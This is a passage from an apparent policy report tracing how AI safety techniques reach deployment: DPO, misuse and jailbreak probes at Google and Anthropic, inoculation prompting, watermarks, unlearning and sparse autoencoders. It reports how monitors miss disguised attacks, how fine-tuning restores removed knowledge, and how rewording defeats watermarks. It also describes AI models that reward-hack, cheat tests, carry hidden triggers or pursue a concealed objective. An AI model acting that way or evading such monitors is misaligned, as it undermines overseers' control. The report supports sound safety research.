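The firms that won small-business grants needed customers and usually investors. An AI safety technique can reach millions of people without either, so the five stages from basic research to a product need some changes to describe its path.

### Six stages for a safety technique

| Stage | What has to exist by the end | Nearest equivalent for a product |
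|---|---|---|
| 1. Paper | A method and a first experiment | Proof of concept |
| 2. Replication on open models | Similar results on other models, which anyone can download | Proof of concept |
| 3. Test at frontier scale | Evidence that the method works on a model like the developer's own | Early-stage technology development |
| 4. Check of cost and side effects | Figures for the extra computing and for any damage to the model's other abilities | Early-stage technology development |
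| 5. Inclusion in training or serving | The method at work in a model offered to users | Product development |
| 6. Upkeep | The method still working on the next model | Production |

Stages 3 and 4 serve as reduction to practice, because a developer that has finished them knows roughly what the technique will cost and what it will do.

The comparison fails in several ways. The developer is often investor, manufacturer and customer at once, so nobody has to found a company, sell a product or convince an outside investor. Developers can usually copy a published method for free, so its inventor earns a reputation and perhaps a job, but no revenue. Adoption is also harder to observe than a product launch, because a developer can start or stop using a technique without telling anyone. The known cases are therefore the ones that developers chose to describe.

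### Direct preference optimization

Six researchers at Stanford University proposed direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023 as a simpler way to train a language model on human preferences (Rafailov, Sharma et al., *Direct Preference Optimization*).

The standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer they will prefer. The main model then generates many answers, and the developer trains it to produce ones that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the main model from changing too much, because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on. The procedure is complicated, expensive and often unstable.

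DPO does without the separate reward model. For any reward function, a known formula describes the model that RLHF is trying to reach. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this formula to give the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Here x is the question and y is an answer. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the original model does. β sets how strongly training holds the two together. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is too expensive to compute. But people always compare two answers to the same question, so Z(x) is the same for both and cancels out when one reward is subtracted from the other. The predicted chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is then

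σ(β log [π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)])

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of the answer people preferred and halved the probability of the other. The ratios are 2 and ½, so the predicted chance that people prefer the first answer is 2 ÷ (2 + ½), or 80%. Before training, both ratios were 1 and the predicted chance was 50%. DPO adjusts the model to raise the predicted chance for the pairs in the data, with the largest adjustments for pairs the model ranks in the wrong order.

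In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the usual form of RLHF. When people compared the two methods, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. The advantage is small, but DPO needed almost no tuning and a much simpler training setup. The evidence on dialogue is weaker, because the only RLHF model they tested did no better than a model without RLHF, so they had to use another method as a stand-in for it.

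Rafailov and colleagues therefore covered stage 1, started stage 2, and answered much of the cost question in stage 4. They did not reach stage 3, because they left much larger models to future work. Many variants followed, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* reviewed the research in March 2025. DPO's best-known use is in Meta's Llama 3 models of 2024. The Stanford paper can't show what Meta tested or changed before using DPO, so DPO is a better guide to the early stages than to the later ones.

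DPO is also only loosely a safety technique. It trains a model to give the kinds of answers people preferred, which may be harmless or just more useful. Developers would have commercial reasons to want it even if it did nothing for safety.

A bridging grant, which pays for the middle stages, would probably have changed little. The US Office of Naval Research and Stanford's own seed grants already supported the research, and a Stanford centre supplied some of the computing. More money could have paid for a test on a model ten times larger, and perhaps brought adoption forward by some months. But any developer with preference data could run that test itself, with less work than RLHF required.

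### Linear probes

Linear probes took nearly ten years to reach deployed AI systems. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give a single score. To train one, researchers label some examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and adjust the probe's weights until the scores separate the two groups, without changing the model.

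*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the probe as a tool for studying neural networks. Bengio was a professor at the University of Montreal, and Canadian research agencies helped fund the work. Alain and Bengio found that a linear rule could separate the categories more easily at each deeper layer. They also showed that probes could reveal problems in a network that its error rate did not show, but they did not propose using probes to guard against misuse.

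Developers wanted such a guard later, once they were selling access to models that could help with cyberattacks or weapons. A developer can have a second language model check every conversation, but this may double the cost if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe costs much less because it reuses activations the first model has already computed.

#### Google DeepMind

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), all at Google DeepMind, describe the company's attempts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that a plain linear probe failed badly on long inputs because it averaged its score over all the tokens. A short harmful request barely changed the score when it was surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code.

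The redesigned probe passes the activations through a small neural network, so it is no longer linear. It then scores windows of ten tokens and uses the highest score.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks disguised by an AI model missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Redesigned probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
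| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The redesigned probe came close to the language model's overall accuracy at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe classified the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the rest, about 8%, the error was lower than with Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. None of these monitors handled disguised attacks well.

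Google selected the probe using a weighted error that counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and almost all users are harmless. With different weights, it might have selected another probe.

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings "informed the successful deployment" of misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. Google has therefore adopted probes, though it may not run the exact design in the paper.

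#### Anthropic

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic researchers Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used probes against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Their system looks for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. While the model writes its answer, a linear probe computes a score from the activations in every layer. If that score passes a threshold, a small language model trained for the purpose also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

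Cunningham and colleagues used open models to compare how much computation probes and separate classifiers need. A probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. Combining a probe with a language-model classifier also caught more attacks than using either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two language-model classifiers.

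In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It used about one-fortieth as much computing as an earlier design in which a language model checked everything. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original system. The other three versions in their comparison flagged between 0.036% and 0.073%, so the main gain over those versions was that the system used less computing.

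The security results are promising but less certain. In about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found about four, so luck could explain part of the difference.

Cunningham and colleagues write that the system "is used to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5". But they describe the December run as a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real conversations without acting on them. Anthropic's paper is clearer than Google's about which design the company used, but less clear about whether that design was already acting on users' conversations.

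#### Upkeep, and what a grant could have done

A probe's weights fit one model's activations, so a new model needs a new probe. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) describes a monitor that works only for a specific target model and a fixed policy on cyber misuse. Whether its results transfer to other deployed systems is still unknown.

Developers who deploy probes also need software to run them on live traffic, which is a complementary asset in Branscomb and Auerswald's sense. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes what this software must do, including requirements that a paper on probe accuracy can ignore. For example, a slow monitoring probe should lose some data instead of delaying the user's answer, and information from one user's request must never leak into another's.

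For much of the period after 2016, a bridging grant would not have helped because the probe, like Corning's strengthened glass before the smartphone, lacked a use. By about 2023, a grant could have paid academics to study long inputs on open models, and they might have found the averaging problem earlier. The work would have been expensive, since Google found that training a probe directly on long inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. But a grant could not have given them activations from Gemini and Claude, or the Google user traffic that Kramár and colleagues used to measure false alarms.

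### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting reached a developer within about four months of publication, but it came only partly from academia. Two papers called *Inoculation Prompting* appeared in October 2025. One, by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), came from University College London, McGill University, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the UK AI Security Institute. The other, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), involved Anthropic staff, Anthropic fellows, and researchers from Redwood Research, Constellation and the training programme MATS.

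The technique deals with training data that teaches a bad habit along with a good one. During training, the researcher adds an instruction that asks for the bad habit, then leaves it out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues' simplest example used maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers normally picks up both habits. If every training example begins with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model still learns to use capitals, at least much of the time, but answers new questions in English. This is probably because the instruction already leads the model to answer in Spanish, so training puts less pressure on it to change its general behaviour.

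Tan and colleagues also tried the method on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced the problem on three datasets. A similar instruction that did not mention the fault did not help, so changing the prompt was not enough by itself.

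The researchers ran the main experiments on GPT-4.1 and repeated several on open Qwen models. They trained GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a copy of a model on their own data. A team that didn't work for a developer could therefore do something close to stage 3, though only with the kinds of training that OpenAI offered.

Wichers and colleagues used smaller open models. In one experiment, they trained a Qwen model only on cheating solutions, which passed the one test shown in the question without solving the general problem. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. The method also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

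In a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Wichers and colleagues listed several limitations of the method: the developer has to know the unwanted behavior in advance, longer training sometimes weakens the effect, and some models became more likely to follow harmful instructions. They had not tested the method in reinforcement learning, but they cited work by Azarbal and others that had.

In a February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic expressed concern that reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in training by a trick instead of by doing the task, could grow into broader misaligned goals. It listed inoculation prompting among its countermeasures "in our highest-risk settings". Anthropic attributed the method to its own research on reward hacking and linked to the post by Wichers and colleagues.

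This confirms that Anthropic used inoculation prompting in training, but not how much effect it had. Anthropic wrote that, despite far more reinforcement learning, behaviour related to reward hacking was not significantly more common than in earlier models, except for some over-eager actions when the model operated a computer. Because the company used several countermeasures together, this result can't be attributed to inoculation prompting alone.

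Wichers and colleagues describe the two projects as concurrent, so the case also doesn't show knowledge simply passing from a university to a company. They credit Tan and colleagues with proposing the name. Anthropic would probably have had the technique without Tan's group, but the second set of experiments gave Anthropic and everyone else more reason to believe that the effect was real.

Much of the testing on harder cases came afterwards. *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026) warned that common fixes can hide misbehaviour until a particular context triggers it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found this weakness in a related method, which marks risky training data with an invented word. Telling the model at test time that it was in "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation" mode increased misbehaviour, even though these prompts didn't contain the invented word.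 *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a more selective version to narrow such triggers.

Realistic data may be another problem. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports that its author had hoped to include a more realistic set of reward hacks in one of the original papers, but none of the prompts tried gave a clean improvement. The published experiments alone therefore give too favourable a picture. Even so, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues) argues that developers will need methods like inoculation alongside monitoring, because some reward hacking will get through whatever they do.

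A bridging grant could hardly have sped up adoption, since Anthropic's staff were already involved and the technique requires little more than editing prompts. A grant might have been more useful if it had paid independent researchers to look for hidden triggers in late 2025, before or while Anthropic was using the method. That would have funded stages 2 and 4 of a technique already at stage 5, which fits poorly with a model in which the stages come in order.

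### How the techniques travelled

Copying from a paper seems to work best when the idea is easy to write down. DPO's central step is a formula, and a competent engineer could implement it from the paper without help from anyone at Stanford. Probes are almost as simple to describe, but copying them took more work. Google tested a design for long inputs that Cunningham and Peng, who also co-wrote the later Anthropic paper, had proposed in 2025. It caught nearly all the long attacks but raised false alarms on 13.6% of harmless long inputs, so Kramár and colleagues had to develop something better. They offered their paper as a case study for other developers. A method can therefore spread between rival developers through published papers, as it did from universities to developers.

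Released code and models mainly helped outside researchers, rather than helping developers adopt techniques. Wichers and colleagues published their code, but several of them were already at Anthropic, so the release was more useful to outsiders who wanted to check or extend the results. Rafailov and colleagues relied on open models and on 170,000 conversations from Anthropic. *Steering RL Training* used an open Qwen model to compare inoculation prompting with several kinds of monitor, including a probe, on a task where the untreated model cheated 79% of the time. Developers thus supply some of the models and data for research that they may later adopt.

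Joint projects let researchers and developers work on several stages at once. Wichers and colleagues ran their experiments on small models, but they had coworkers who knew what went wrong in training large ones. That probably helps explain the short delay before the technique was adopted, though it needed no new hardware or software and so would have been quick to adopt anyway.

Branscomb would probably have expected people to matter most, since he testified in 1998 that knowledge spreads best when young scientists move into companies. He said they bring tacit knowledge as well as knowledge that can be written down. He also mentioned professors who consult one day a week.

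Inoculation prompting depends partly on tacit knowledge, because someone who has tried dozens of prompts will probably choose a better one than someone who has only read the paper. Wichers and colleagues found that an instruction to "behave" as if the user's answer was correct worked much better than one to "respond" as if it was, which the theory doesn't predict. Their rule of thumb is to choose the prompt that most strongly elicits the unwanted behavior before training, but the correlation between elicitation and effectiveness was only 0.57 in two of the four settings where they could measure it.

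Anthropic's fellowship programme comes close to what Branscomb described, since it puts researchers in contact with the company's staff while they are still working on the idea. But these cases support his claim only modestly. Author lists show where people worked when they published but omit where they learned their methods and where they went next, so they are much better evidence of joint projects than of job changes. DPO also suggests a limit to the claim, because when a formula contains most of what engineers need to know, they can use the technique without involving its inventor.

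## Why have other safety techniques stopped short?

Direct preference optimization, linear probes and inoculation prompting all reached developers, so they can't show what separates the techniques that developers adopt from the ones they don't. Techniques that stopped earlier are better evidence on this point. There are at least five reasons why a technique might stop:

- Money: researchers needed a grant for the next experiment and didn't get one.
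- Access: they needed a model, data or user traffic that only a developer has.
- Evidence: nobody has published a test that would settle whether the technique works.
- Technical merit: the technique does the job badly, or a rival does it better or more cheaply.
- Motive: it works well enough, but the developer expects to lose more than it gains by using it.

The reasons can overlap. For example, tests cost money, and a developer with no interest in a technique is unlikely to give outsiders the access they need to test it.

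### Randomized smoothing

An attacker can usually make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have published many defences against attacks on AI models, but a large share have failed under determined testing. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) instead sought a proof that no sufficiently small change, even one nobody has thought of yet, can alter the label.

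Their method works with any existing classifier. It makes many copies of the photograph, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and has the classifier label them all. The most common label is the answer. The random noise is much larger than the attacker's change, so the change has little effect on the answer.

The answer is then certain to stay the same for any change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

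Here σ is the amount of noise, p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B is the probability that it gets the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1).

Suppose σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Then R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. For comparison, a change of size 1.0 could turn one pixel value from its minimum to its maximum, or shift a thousand values by 8 each on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger R without knowing more about the classifier than the two label probabilities.

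They tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs on which random guessing is right 0.1% of the time.

| Size of change | Accuracy guaranteed against it | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise protects against larger changes but makes the photographs harder to recognise, so ordinary accuracy falls. Still, no other method with a proof had worked on ImageNet at all.

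Large language models are much harder to protect in this way, partly because the method takes so much computing. Engineers can only estimate p_A from samples. Even if 100 noisy copies all get the same label, an engineer can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 93%. If all the remaining probability is assigned to the runner-up label, R is 1.5σ. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, R rises to 3.8σ, so a thousand times as much computing extends the guarantee only about two and a half times. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the method usually needs tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input, and calls this impractical for large models. If a chatbot's answer costs a tenth of a cent, 10,000 samples cost $10 for a single input.

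Smoothing is also poorly suited to text, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Researchers have instead masked random words, which gives guarantees that cover changes to a limited number of words. *CluCERT* (2025), an attempt to make such guarantees stronger with less computation, describes the use of smoothing on text as limited.

The most serious problem is that people who attack chatbots don't need to keep their changes small. An attacker who alters a photograph usually wants it to look the same to a person, but someone who wants instructions for making a weapon can rewrite the whole request, set it in a story or spread it over ten messages. A proof that changing three words won't work gives little protection against these attacks.

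Research on randomized smoothing continues, with *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* appearing in 2026. The earlier *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* studied how the guarantee shrinks with fewer samples and tested the method against jailbreaks hidden in images, but did not cover changes to text. The method does not seem to have reached any frontier developer's chatbot, mainly because of its technical limits. More money would pay for more samples, but the guarantee would still cover only small changes. The method may still be useful where small changes are the real threat, such as tampering with what a robot's camera sees.

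### Text watermarks

A text watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words that lets a detector later identify text the model probably wrote. *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues at the University of Maryland (2023), proposed one of the best-known designs and won an Outstanding Paper award at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning.

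A language model writes by scoring every possible next token and then picking one partly at random. In the Maryland scheme, the previous token seeds a random number generator, which sorts the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token before the model picks. The bonus makes a green token more likely when several words would do equally well, but it makes almost no difference when only one word fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

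The detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens, without needing the model. It then calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. In one of the paper's examples, a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the text has 36 tokens. Someone who knew nothing about the lists would use about 9 green tokens, give or take 2.6, but this text has 28. So z is 19 ÷ 2.6, or about 7.3 (the paper gives 7.4), which would happen by chance less than once in a trillion times.

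Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging any text with a z above 4, which would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 human texts. At this threshold, they detected 98.4% of 200-token passages that a small open model wrote from news prompts. Most of the misses were predictable text, including passages the model had memorised. Computer code is similarly difficult because it often leaves little choice about what comes next.

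By early 2023, a published watermark could therefore be run with almost no extra compute and without retraining the model. Google and OpenAI each had their own method, and they made different decisions.

#### Google goes first

Google built its watermark, SynthID-Text, into Gemini in 2024. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), the company believed this was the first large-scale use of a text watermark.

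SynthID-Text belongs to a family of methods that Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) traces to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. A model normally uses a random number to choose between similarly likely words, such as "overcast" and "grey". With the watermark, a secret key and the last few words determine that number. These methods don't add a bonus to some words, so each word still comes up about as often as before, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices match it.

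Google compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of about 20 million Gemini responses, some with the watermark and some without, and found no significant difference. A university could not have run this test, because it has no such users. But Google DeepMind (2024) also warned, when announcing the watermark, that it "isn't a silver bullet".

#### OpenAI waits

OpenAI had a working text watermark by August 2024 but had not released it, for reasons it gave in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The method was highly accurate and survived paraphrasing, but a user could defeat it by translating the text or having another model reword it. OpenAI also worried about stigmatising people who use AI to help them write in a second language. It pointed out that even a low error rate produces many false alarms on a large volume of text. For example, a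 detector with a 1% error rate would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million human essays.

There was also a commercial reason for the delay. TechSpot reported that 30% of surveyed ChatGPT users said they would use the chatbot less if it had a watermark, and described this as probably the main reason. OpenAI did not confirm that, but its spokesperson called the method "technically promising" and said the company was weighing important risks (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

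OpenAI's technical objections were reasonable, but similar ones applied to Google's watermark, so the objections alone can't explain why Google went ahead and OpenAI did not.

#### Both companies, and Anthropic, in 2026

In 2026 the European Union began to require machine-readable marks on AI-generated text. In August, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would carry a version of the SynthID-Text watermark. The company applied it worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. By late 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also listed many older models as carrying the watermark, but access to the detector was still restricted.

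OpenAI had meanwhile adopted Google's SynthID for images and then for audio, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). On 5 October, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) announced a text watermark that uses the company's own method, textGrain. OpenAI is adding the watermark to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and business customers elsewhere can choose to turn it on.

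OpenAI's text watermark still has the weaknesses the company described in 2024. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It does substantially worse on mathematics, and changing a quarter of the words reduces detection to 17%. The Maryland scheme did better on 200-token passages at a much stricter threshold, but it was tested on news text with a small model and used a bonus that changed the model's word probabilities. Its results were therefore probably a poor guide to commercial use.

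OpenAI thus released a watermark in 2026 despite the kinds of flaws it had cited in 2024 as reasons to wait. This suggests that it had mainly lacked a motive to release one earlier. A grant would not have helped, since OpenAI already had the money, the model and a method it considered accurate. The Maryland scheme had a different outcome, because Google and Anthropic both chose a rival design that does not favour particular words.

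### Removing dangerous knowledge

A language model may learn facts from its training data that would help someone make a biological weapon. Developers train models to refuse requests for them, but the models still have the knowledge. Researchers have tried to remove it after training, which they call unlearning, or to keep it out by filtering the training data.

Circuit breaking is one of the stronger methods for suppressing knowledge after training. Researchers train a small add-on to keep the model's activations unchanged on ordinary text and, on text about the dangerous subject, to point them in a direction unrelated to the original one, so that the model can't use what it learned. This takes much less compute than training a new model.

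The knowledge that these techniques try to remove tends to come back. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can consistently undo existing protections. They quote earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a capability instead of removing it. The problem is most serious for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

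O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested filtering instead. They used a language model to list telltale terms from biology papers, then flagged every document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the main training data. Their stronger filter removed all of these. A milder version, for the last phase of training, passed them to a small classifier that kept the harmless ones. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 chips, less than 1% of the computing used for training.

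They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some not, and compared filtering with circuit breaking.

| Test | Filtered data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Less knowledge than the unfiltered model | Slightly better than filtering |
| Scoring each answer without showing the options | About as good as guessing | Slightly worse than filtering |
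| Retraining on 305 million tokens of biology papers | Protection largely held | Protection gave way much sooner |
| Retraining on Wikipedia articles | No effect | Protection quickly failed |
| Giving the model a passage that contains the answer | Model used the passage | Model mostly failed to use it |
| Retraining and giving the passage | Protection failed | Protection failed |

Filtering had no noticeable effect on the models' other abilities. Combining it with circuit breaking protected better than either alone, but also failed the last test. The researchers also tried training models on false information about biological threats, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

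There are some reasons for caution. The test questions cover harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones, and some are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original questions, so O'Brien and colleagues used stricter subsets. The models were also far smaller than frontier models, which might work out missing facts from the biology that remains. The longest retraining attack took only 17 hours on two chips, so a determined group could easily go further.

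Frontier developers' practices are less clear. O'Brien and colleagues found that several, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had given precise details about what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they checked the results. If the statements are accurate, these developers have adopted filtering in some form, but outsiders can't tell whether it works at that scale. Academics can't easily test this, because they would need a developer's training data and enough computing power to train a frontier model both with and without filtering.

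Developers that keep their models' weights private also have less need for filtering, since they can monitor users and block requests. But O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering could help these developers too. A company could train a model without the dangerous knowledge, then let trusted biologists connect the model to a database containing it. The filtered model's ability to use passages it is given would then be an advantage.

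Unlearning stopped short as a defence against retraining mainly because another technique works better. It is still useful as a second layer, and developers can apply it to a finished model when someone discovers a new danger. Filtering mainly lacks evidence from frontier models.

### Sparse autoencoders

The numbers inside a language model are hard to interpret one at a time, because each of them usually contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to separate the concepts. It rewrites the list of activations, x, as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

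x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a pattern of activations, called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. The constant b is a baseline. Training adjusts the network to keep the error in this sum small, while a penalty on the f values pushes most of them to zero. Researchers then read the texts in which a feature is strongest and try to name it. One feature might respond to legal language, and another to threats.

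Sparse autoencoders are attractive because researchers don't have to decide in advance which concepts to look for. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the method as effective for this kind of open-ended discovery and proposed a better way to train it. According to a Google DeepMind progress update, scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models was one of two main goals of the company's interpretability team at about that time. The technique therefore had the support of a wealthy company with its own models and specialists.

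In 2025 the same team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which the researchers called "really good and cheap". The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

This result makes sense because researchers train a probe for the task itself. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary without reference to the task, so the dictionary may lack the right feature, and the autoencoder's approximation of the activations may leave out useful information.

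Other tests gave similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on tasks such as finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data. SAEs looked promising at first, but simpler methods did about as well. Kantamneni and Engels note that several earlier successes each came from a detailed study of a single example, with comparisons of varying rigour. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win".

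The two studies are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But they had helped to develop sparse autoencoders at Google, so any bias would probably have favoured the technique. Some of the researchers later worked on the rival technique, probes. János Kramár, who co-wrote the Google comparison, and Joshua Engels are the first two names on the 2026 paper about Gemini's misuse probes. Google therefore kept at least some of the people who had learned to work with activations, even though it gave up on using sparse autoencoders for this purpose.

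Auditing differs because auditors often don't know what they are looking for, so they have no labelled examples to train a probe on. In an exercise that Anthropic published in March 2025, four teams investigated a model deliberately trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. Because they had several methods, their success doesn't show that they needed sparse autoencoders. Later that year, Anthropic examined sparse autoencoder features when it assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5, to check whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

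As monitors, sparse autoencoders therefore lost to probes on technical merit. At least one developer has used sparse autoencoders in audits, but there is little evidence on whether simpler methods would find the same problems.

### Which of these are losses?

| Technique | How far it got | Main reason it stopped or stalled | Loss to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing for chatbots | Research | Technical merit | Small |
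| OpenAI's text watermark | In use from 2026 | Motive | A delay of about two years |
| Unlearning as a defence against retraining | Research on open models | Technical merit | Small, if developers filter instead |
| Data filtering | In use, according to developers | Evidence | Nobody outside can check the results |
| Sparse autoencoders as monitors | Tests inside Google | Technical merit | Probably none |
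| Sparse autoencoders in audits | In use at Anthropic | Evidence | Unclear |

Lack of money was not the main obstacle for any of these five techniques, although more funding would have helped with some of the experiments. But this is weak evidence that money rarely matters, because all five are well known and have many papers about them. A technique whose funding ended after one small experiment would leave little to study.

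When a better rival wins, the public usually gains. Google's users are better off with a cheap monitor that works than with an elegant one that works less well, and researchers who stop improving the weaker method can work on something else. This is selection in the Darwinian Sea sense, and accuracy and cost were sensible criteria for it.

The watermark is more like General Electric's low-cost X-ray detectors, which the company would not pay for alone even though patients would have benefited. If OpenAI had released the watermark earlier, it might have helped teachers and websites recognise unedited ChatGPT text. It would also have led to some false accusations, and determined cheats could have got round it, so the delay did some harm, but probably not much.

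If developers filter training data well, the public may already have most of the direct benefit, but it doesn't have the results. A developer that has trained large models on filtered data may know whether the 2025 findings hold at that scale. If it keeps this to itself, the makers of open-weight models, who need the technique most, have to repeat the work at their own expense.

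## Do safety techniques lack resources, or does the developer lack a reason to adopt them?

Most safety techniques never become well known, so the few that do can't show how often money, access or motive is the obstacle. Surveys of researchers, counts of papers and comparisons of developers cover many more cases, though in less detail. They suggest that academics lack several resources in the middle stages, above all access to frontier models, and that developers leave some working methods unused.

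### Computing power, money and time

To test a safety technique on a large model, an academic needs GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

Four GPUs can be enough for publishable research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median was four GPUs among the papers that reported how many they used. The true median may be higher, because in 65 of the 140 cases that Hao and colleagues could check, the first author had used more GPUs than the paper stated.

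But four GPUs are too few for a model of frontier size. Each parameter usually takes up two bytes, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 gigabytes and fits easily on one 80-gigabyte chip. A model with a trillion parameters would need 25 of these chips just to hold it, and several times more to train it. An academic with four GPUs can write the paper and repeat the experiment on small open models, but can't run the next test, at frontier scale. The valley of death model predicts a shortage of resources at about this point.

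*Resource Democratization*, by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, surveyed more than 500 AI researchers and found them more concerned about talent and data than about computing power. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that ran the survey, reports that the heaviest users of computing power were the most concerned about it. The results came out by 2024, and computing needs have grown since. Researchers also tend to choose projects that suit their equipment, so someone who has never considered testing a frontier model won't complain about lacking the chips for it.

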